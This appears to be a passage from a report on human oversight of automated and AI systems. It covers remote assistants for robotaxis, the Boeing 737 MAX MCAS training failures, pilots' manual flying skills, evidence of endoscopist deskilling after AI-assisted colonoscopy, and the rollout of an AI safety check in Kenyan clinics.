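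### Test drivers and remote assistants in 2026

Companies that want to run driverless vehicles still start with a person in the driver's seat. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that extend the state's permits to heavy trucks. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains that these rules require manufacturers to test with a safety driver before moving to driverless operation. California's earlier rules already required test operators to have special training and to monitor the vehicle actively whenever they were not driving it.

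When a vehicle has no driver, much of the human work moves to remote assistants, who help it from an office when it can't resolve a situation. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, has about 70 of them on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A specially trained team in the United States responds to collisions and deals with the police.

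Waymo's remote assistants advise the car but do not steer it. In rare cases, some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but they have done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

This arrangement avoids the task at which Vasquez failed, because no assistant has to watch a road for hours in case something goes wrong. It works only if the car can detect that it needs help. Uber's car did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone in an office to help. The software and the brakes have to handle sudden hazards without human help.

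Remote assistants can also have too much to do. If each car needs help once an hour and each request takes a minute, an assistant with 43 cars is busy for 43 minutes of every hour. At two requests per car, the assistant has 86 minutes of work each hour, so cars wait in traffic or the assistant rushes the answers. Anyone judging whether staffing is adequate therefore needs to know how often the cars need help.

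The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) questioned seven developers, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, about their remote staff, and all seven refused to disclose how often these staff intervene. The office added, in a letter asking the federal road safety regulator to act, that the companies differ in what qualifications they require of these staff, where the staff work and how much connection delay they allow.

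## Airline cockpits: the 737 MAX and the upkeep of manual flying

Most of the airline pilots who moved to the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 and 2018 had never heard of MCAS, the software that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. Vasquez, by contrast, knew that her car's software could fail. Much of the public evidence on how Boeing planned the pilots' training comes from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Aviation also has a longer-term training problem, which is that pilots who let computers fly for years may lose skills they need when the computers fail.

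### How one sensor could push the nose down

In 2011 Boeing responded to a new fuel-efficient Airbus by updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new, larger engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle tended to raise the nose further, and in one test manoeuvre the control column did not resist the pilot's pull as smoothly as the rules required.

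Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It worked as follows:

1. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.
2. If that sensor reported a high angle while the pilots were flying by hand, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. If the sensor went on reporting a high angle, MCAS could activate again, even after the pilots had corrected the first movement.
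4. If the pilots did not correct it, the control column became harder to pull. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column was too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

MCAS was conventional automation that followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Its weakness was that it did not compare the two sensors. In a hypothetical case where each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000 and the sensors fail independently, requiring both to agree would reduce false signals from one flight in 100,000 to one in 10 billion.

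Boeing relied on the pilots to counter a false activation. They could cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches, and federal guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents. The committee found no evidence that the company shared it with airlines, pilots or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and no rule required it to.

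### Why MCAS was missing from the manual

After a staff meeting in 2013, a Boeing employee wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as an extension of an older system that adjusted the stabiliser. The company denies hiding MCAS, and it named the system to regulators and some customers. A 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines had two slides about it.

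On 30 March 2016, the MAX programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and gave it more power over the stabiliser. A few hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company delete MCAS from the crew manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed, and its training specialists learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

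The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign either. In 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud charges over what Boeing had told the FAA. If he did not know, the decision about what to teach pilots was based on an outdated description of the aircraft. Any organisation that updates software faces the same risk unless its engineers have to tell its trainers about each change. Kahn and colleagues also compare the design philosophies of Boeing and Airbus, and recommend that developers justify any departure from an established philosophy and make it clear to existing users.

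### The price of a simulator session

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to qualify on the MAX through "Level B" training, which needs no simulator. The chief project engineer called this a "design objective". In July 2014, Boeing announced that these pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA made that decision. The FAA approved a computer course that it estimated pilots could complete in about two hours.

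A contract with Southwest, signed in December 2011, put a price on failure:

**Boeing's cost = $1 million × MAX aircraft delivered to Southwest + training costs beyond 10 hours**

The first part applied if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. The second applied if the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training. In January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so the first part alone could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

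The clause made sense for Southwest, which was insuring itself against an expense it could not control. But it also meant that Boeing would lose money if anyone discovered that pilots needed more training, and Boeing knew more about the aircraft than anyone else. A buyer who wants honest advice on training would do better to negotiate the cost of the training separately, or to get the advice from someone with no financial stake in the answer.

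Simulators were also scarce. In January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. If two pilots shared each three-hour session and the simulator ran 20 hours a day, training them all would take 315 days. An airline therefore risked being unable to use its new aircraft, in addition to paying for the sessions.

The goal affected the aircraft's design, too. Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature that would have raised costs and might have led regulators to require simulator training. FAA specialists in Seattle objected to the goal in 2015 and listed six systems that might need more training, but MCAS was not among them. The FAA later accepted that Boeing had resolved the specialists' concerns.

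Some airlines asked for more training than the FAA required. In June 2017 Forkner complained in a message to a colleague that Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, might want a simulator to fly the MAX, and called the airline "idiots". The next day Forkner emailed an airline that was considering simulator sessions to say there was "absolutely no reason" for them. Six months later Forkner boasted of talking airlines out of extra training and saving Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". The technical pilots had already won a company award for their part in the Level B course.

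Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee that the goal was safety. They said a pilot might fly the older 737 in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon, and would make fewer mistakes if both handled alike. This is a good reason to make the aircraft similar, but it does not justify not telling pilots about a remaining difference. Boeing meant MCAS to act only near a stall, so pilots would rarely encounter it in normal flying and were likely to discover it only when it went wrong.

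### The crashes

The day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees wrong. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

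The next crew therefore had neither training on MCAS nor a record of what had worked. On 29 October 2018 they took off as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but a software error that Boeing had known about for over a year had disabled it on more than 80% of MAX aircraft.

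In the following two weeks, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency directive, and neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system in a message to airlines on 10 November. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. The written message did not prevent a second crash, which fits the weak effect of warnings in the Berlin experiments.

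The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200, yet a senior FAA official blamed poor flying for the crash. The Ethiopian Airlines captain had more than 5,500, although the first officer had only 207. In any case, FAA guidance is that coping with a failure should not require exceptional skill.

### How much training could have done

The flight to Jakarta is the best evidence that a crew that knew what to do could save a MAX. But it is only one flight, and the third pilot, who had no controls to handle, could concentrate on the problem.

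A simulator requirement would not have been enough. Instructors working from a manual that did not mention MCAS would have had no reason to have pilots practise responding to its failure. Ethiopian Airlines was among the first to buy a MAX simulator, but the captain of flight 302 had reportedly not trained on it. The simulators also had faults. In February 2018 a Boeing employee counted 180 discrepancy reports on the simulator near London, and two colleagues agreed that they would not put their families on an aircraft whose pilots had trained on a MAX simulator.

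Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist who testified to the House committee, said that pilots should have practised with MCAS working and with it failing, and should have practised the recovery steps. This is the kind of failure exposure that the Berlin group tested. Trainers can provide it only if someone tells them that the function exists and how it can fail.

Boeing reversed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. That September, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London to review Boeing's proposed course, Good Morning America reported. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. It required pilots to complete simulator training first, including recovery from a runaway stabiliser and a false angle-of-attack reading. Boeing also had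 to change the software so that MCAS compared both sensors and activated only once for each high-angle event. The training and the redesign back each other up in case a crew forgets its training or the redesign fails unexpectedly.

MCAS was simple and mostly invisible, so the case offers little evidence about how people come to trust an AI system they use every day. For training policy, it shows that operators cannot judge how much to trust a function they have never heard of. An airline, hospital or office that lets the supplier decide what its staff need to know should ask what the supplier would lose by recommending more training.

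### Sixteen pilots without their computers

Even a pilot who knows about every system on board may spend years watching computers do the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how much of their own flying skill pilots retain. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours in a NASA simulator with a copilot who carried out routine requests but offered no advice.

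The researchers took away the automation in stages. Pilots first flew with the autopilot on. Then they steered by hand while a display called the flight director showed them which way to move the controls, and finally they flew from the basic instruments alone. In other runs they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer that normally follows the route.

| Task without the usual automation | Significant errors |
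|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival, from basic instruments | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Keep within 10 knots of the assigned speed during arrival, from basic instruments | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots |
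| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and moving the controls had held up fairly well. During arrival, they did not make significantly more errors flying from basic instruments than on autopilot, even though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off. They had serious trouble keeping track of the flight. They could operate the radio equipment but lost their place in the procedure, and four read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without an error. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

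Pilots sometimes performed worse with partial automation than with none. After abandoning a landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they steered by hand while the computer controlled the engines, but two of 32 when they flew entirely by hand. An airline that lets pilots switch off only the autopilot may be giving them practice at a different task from the one they will face in an emergency.

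### Faulty instruments and wandering thoughts

The researchers also made three instruments fail and, without telling the pilots, switched off the system that normally announces such faults. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many still made errors. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed from their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had another altimeter that worked. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

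The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would match what happened to the Berlin students and the Patriot crews.

About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the flight made up 20% of the answers with the flight management computer on, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more errors when they navigated by themselves. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering was associated with about 31% of the variation in errors (0.56 squared). With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

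Casner and colleagues infer from this that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they let their minds drift. Alternatively, some people may be less attentive with or without a computer. The study tested each pilot once and did not compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot show how much skill anyone had lost. A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues set out to extend, provides stronger evidence that skills decay. After four months without flying, its trainees had kept their control skills but were much worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

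Casner and colleagues recommend more practice flying by basic instruments and much more frequent practice of navigation and fault-finding, some of which pilots could do on an ordinary computer. They also consider training pilots to monitor more actively, but doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails. Their reassuring result about hand-flying applies only to pilots who mastered it early in their careers, as all 16 in the study had. Airlines cannot assume the same of future pilots if flight schools cut that training. Doctors who learn their work with AI may likewise never acquire the skill to do it unaided.

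### From encouragement to advice

The FAA had raised the problem of manual flying before the study appeared. In January 2013 it issued a safety alert after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, both in training and on ordinary flights, but did not require them to do so.

Three years later the Department of Transportation's inspector general audited the FAA's handling of cockpit automation and found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. It also lacked an adequate process for assessing their manual skills or their ability to monitor the automation. Nobody could therefore say whether the 2013 alert had changed what pilots did. Flight recorders show when the autopilot is off, so an airline could track hand-flying through the kind of safety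 management system that Uber's test unit lacked. It would be harder to track whether a pilot is following the navigation, but Casner and colleagues' evidence suggests that this skill needs attention more than hand-flying does.

The FAA replaced its alert in 2017 with one that urged airlines to write policies for keeping pilots proficient. In November 2022 it published a longer advisory circular on flight path management, which means planning and controlling the aircraft's course, speed and height. The circular treats hand-flying, use of the automation and monitoring as connected skills. This approach is closer to what the 747 pilots needed than the original advice to fly by hand more often, but the circular is not binding either.

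Practicing manual flying on passenger flights adds some risk, because a pilot flying by hand in busy airspace has less attention for radio calls and other traffic and leaves more of the monitoring to the copilot. Airlines can reduce that risk by limiting practice to quiet conditions, but pilots then get little practice in the conditions where they are most likely to need the skill. Simulator sessions can provide that practice, but airlines and Boeing were trying to avoid that expense with the MAX.

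### European proposals for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation in November 2025 on its first proposed standards for AI in aviation. They cover machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, and address both human factors and software reliability. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the standards to particular branches of aviation. Licensing and training rules are set within those branches, so detailed training requirements for pilots or air traffic controllers would have to come in the second proposal.

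A rule that requires training "on the AI system" would leave the hardest choices undecided. The MAX pilots had an approved course, but it omitted MCAS. In Casner's study, pilots who said their refresher training covered puzzling instruments did no better when the instruments failed. A useful training rule would have to make developers disclose every function that can act on the aircraft, and make operators practise without the AI often enough to keep track of the flight themselves. It would also have to require new training whenever an update changes what the system can do, as the 2016 redesign of MCAS did.

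## Colonoscopy in Poland: detection rates after routine AI use

A study of colonoscopies at four Polish clinics compared the same doctors before and after they began using AI, whereas Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots only once. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI.

### What the software marks and what doctors count

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. The aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports that doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice.

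The AI analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor then decides whether to remove it. The software does not steer the camera, so it cannot mark a growth hidden behind a fold.

The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate:

**adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies**

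Patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, probably because those doctors inspect more carefully. But a colonoscopy in which the doctor finds one adenoma and misses three counts as much towards the rate as one in which the doctor finds all four. The rate also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones.

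### Nineteen doctors before and after

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics installed the AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial called ACCEPT. The system then switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared about three months before installation with three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 procedures with the AI to give doctors time to get used to it.

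| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The main comparison, between the first two rows, shows that unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues left out the third row because it measures the doctor and the software together. If the software catches what an inattentive doctor overlooks, the combined rate can stay the same while the doctor gets worse.

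The fall in detection may have mattered less to patients than its size suggests. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the growths closest to becoming cancer, per procedure in both periods. They found cancer in six unaided procedures before AI was introduced and in eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that most of the additional missed growths were less dangerous ones.

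### Was it the AI?

The days with AI were chosen at random, but the date the clinics installed it was not, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection. The largest change was in workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more regardless of the AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the suspension could have distorted their result. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to test Osmani's explanation.

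The mix of patients also changed after the AI was introduced. More were men, who have more adenomas, but the median age was three years lower. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. They could adjust only for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues had argued that the short period was an advantage, since experienced doctors' skills would not normally drift much in that time. That makes ordinary drift an unlikely cause, but it also counts against a true loss of skill, and a change of habit is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on. Doctors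 who get used to waiting for the AI to draw a box might search less actively when it is off. A hospital might be able to correct a habit with reminders and longer appointments, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

The data are too sparse to show much about any one doctor, because the doctors averaged only 42 unaided procedures each before the AI arrived and 34 afterwards. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that his own rate might vary by eight percentage points or more by chance in so small a sample. His estimate is about right, since a doctor whose true rate is 28% will record a rate at least seven points too high or too low over 42 procedures about one time in three.

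The clinic with the highest starting detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues recognise that an unusually good autumn followed by a normal winter would produce the same pattern. That could explain why rates fell further at some clinics than at others, but it explains less well why they fell at all four.

A comparison with similar clinics that did not use AI during the same months would have settled much of this argument. In December 2025, replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called it hypothesis-generating and said that better trials must determine whether the effect is real.

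### Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

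Among the six experienced doctors, the detection rate was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

This result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so it includes a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which lasted years, and their improvement could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade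 once doctors stop using AI.

The longest study comes from a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed the hospital for three years and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who started with high rates maintained them, and those who started with low rates neither improved nor got worse. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced doctors, because the Polish study included none.

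*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate, although the two groups of patients were well matched. The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. Patients were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in some unmeasured way. If the letter is right, a hospital's detection rate could rise while its care got worse.

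### Better results with the AI on

An AI system can improve results while it is in use even if its users become worse at working without it. The strongest recent evidence of such improvement is a randomised breast-screening trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026). Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

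Those percentages describe radiologists and software working together. They do not show how well the same radiologists would read a mammogram if the software failed, so they neither support nor contradict the Polish result.

The benefit of having the AI on during colonoscopy is less certain. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points. But in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already had high rates, the increase was not statistically significant, and most of the extra adenomas were tiny. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports that US health records from 2022–2025 showed more adenomas found and fewer cancers between examinations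 than those from 2015–2019, but much besides AI changed between those periods. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

The Polish figures also suggest a flaw in the randomised trials. Before the clinics installed the AI, the doctors' detection rate was 28.4%. Afterwards, the same doctors' rate was 25.3% with the AI on and 22.4% with it off. Comparing only the two later rates would make the AI appear to add about three points. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial that compares colonoscopies with and without AI will overstate its benefit. To know whether detection has improved, a hospital needs a record of its rate from before the installation.

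### Practising without the AI

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors should maintain their ability to detect growths unaided and to judge the AI's advice. They propose scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. Another letter in the same issue recommends AI-free sessions for trainees. Neither letter cites a trial showing that such sessions preserve detection.

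In the Polish study, doctors did 47% of their procedures without AI after it was installed, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the fall, switching it off now and then will not be enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their rate did not fall, but neither study varied the amount of AI-free work to measure its effect.

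If the AI helps, AI-free sessions with real patients will also miss some adenomas. Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and turns the AI off for 100 of them. If the AI raises the detection rate by three percentage points, as in the Polish comparison, about three patients a year would leave with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. If it raises the rate by 8.1 points, as in the pooled trials, about eight would.

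Practice on recorded procedures would avoid that drawback. The doctor could mark growths in old videos and then see where they actually were. This would take staff time, perhaps an hour a month per doctor, and someone would have to choose and label the videos. Doctors could not use videos to practice moving the camera to expose hidden areas, but they still do that themselves when using the AI.

Staff might welcome the practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

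### Tracking unaided performance

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advises clinics to monitor detection before, during and after they introduce AI, and to consider withdrawing it if performance suffers. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out this advice in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, basing it on expert opinion. They found no study that had tested training in working with the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues add that hospitals should audit results with and without AI separately, since a combined figure could hide a decline.

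Such an audit requires many AI-free procedures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need roughly 820 unaided procedures from before it introduced AI and another 820 from after. A doctor who did 250 unaided colonoscopies a year would take more than three years to complete the second set. Tracking each clinician by detection rate alone would therefore raise many false alarms and miss many real declines. Pooling data from a department's doctors gives an answer sooner but doesn't identify who needs help.

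Clinics that already record detection rates would pay little more to separate them by AI use. Norway's measure is cheaper still because it does not require laboratory results, but doctors have to estimate the size of each growth by eye. Clinics could also measure how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel, which provides information from every procedure, even when there is nothing to find. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes software that assesses quality from video of the procedure. The software could make this tracking affordable, but a hospital would first have to check that its scores predict what doctors miss.

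Hospitals should also record whether doctors use the AI at all. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026). Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using the system because its false alarms distracted them. Thirteen interviews cannot establish a general pattern, but a single rule about AI-free practice would make little sense in a department like that, because the early-career doctors might need more unaided work and most of the late-career doctors already work without the AI.

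### Outages and an acceptable loss of skill

Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that doctors used to AI might perform worse than they did before adopting it if a cyber-attack or computer fault made it unavailable. A hospital can prepare by deciding in advance which examinations to postpone, allowing more time for the rest and assigning them to doctors who still work well without AI. Writing such a plan takes little work, but using it means delays for patients. None of the colonoscopy studies tested a plan of this kind.

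How much skill a hospital should pay to preserve depends partly on how often the AI is unavailable. Measured against the doctors' detection rate before the AI arrived:

**average change = share of procedures with AI on × gain with AI on − share with AI off × loss with AI off**

In a hypothetical example, compared with the rate before AI was introduced, detection is five points higher when the AI is on and six points lower when it is off. If the AI is available for 98% of procedures, average detection rises by about 4.8 points. It would rise as long as the AI was on for more than about 55% of procedures. At 1,000 colonoscopies a year, the 2% done without AI would mean about one additional patient with a missed adenoma. AI-free sessions for 100 real patients would lead to more missed adenomas than that, even if they fully preserved every doctor's skill. A hospital with a dependable system could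 reasonably accept some deskilling and spend the money on keeping the system running.

That argument fails if the gain is not real. In the Polish clinics, the detection rate with the AI on was three percentage points lower than before they adopted it, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the AI caused that drop, the clinics would have been worse off even with a system that never failed.

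Doctors also need skill while the AI is running, to expose the bowel lining, reject false alarms and notice growths the software misses. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors freed from constant searching could give more attention to such tasks, in which case losing some searching ability would be acceptable. A hospital can accept that loss more safely if its doctors still find the large and unusual growths that the software overlooks, so it should audit detection of those growths separately from detection of small ones.

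Trainees are a harder case, because they may never acquire the skill that experienced doctors can do without. The little evidence on them is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But the study had only six doctors, too few to justify giving up unaided training.

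## An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics: coaching, measurement and patient outcomes

Like some of the Canadian endoscopists, clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, made little use of their AI, which checked their work. They often ignored it when it was right. Penda's managers responded with coaching and individual performance figures.

Penda's 16 clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship, and who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor in the room.

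### From a button to a background check

Penda introduced its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. In the first version, the officer clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, and OpenAI's GPT-4o commented on the case. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found from system logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) reported that the first version reached about 60% of visits.

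Some officers told Obong’o and colleagues that they used the tool only for complex or ambiguous cases. A tool that works on request depends on people knowing when they need help, and an officer who mistakes a serious illness for a familiar one has no reason to use it.

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, the model checks it and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and produces a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can leave the decision unchanged.

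Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. An early version showed nothing when the model flagged no problem, so officers waited in case a warning was coming. Penda added a green tick to show that they could continue.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the check worked. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended a heart examination. Njeri heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

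### A month of training, then active management

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the 57 clinicians who had the tool with the 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits in total, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. The model still checked every visit for clinicians without the tool but did not show them its alerts, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

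Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red":

**left-in-red rate = visits in which at least one final check was red ÷ all visits**

If an officer fixes the problem, the model checks again and usually returns yellow or green. So if a visit ends in red, the officer missed the alert, did not read it or decided not to act on it.

In the first month, clinicians were trained at the start but not actively managed. They ended 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and found most of them sound. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the unresolved alerts to clinicians not knowing how important red alerts were.

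From March, Penda added three kinds of management:

- **Connection.** Respected colleagues in each clinic, called peer champions, explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others one to one. In teaching sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert.
- **Measurement.** Managers tracked how each clinician responded to alerts, and coached those who seldom acted on them.
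- **Incentives.** Each clinician received a personal left-in-red rate and a ranking among colleagues. Managers publicly recognised people and clinics that used the tool well.

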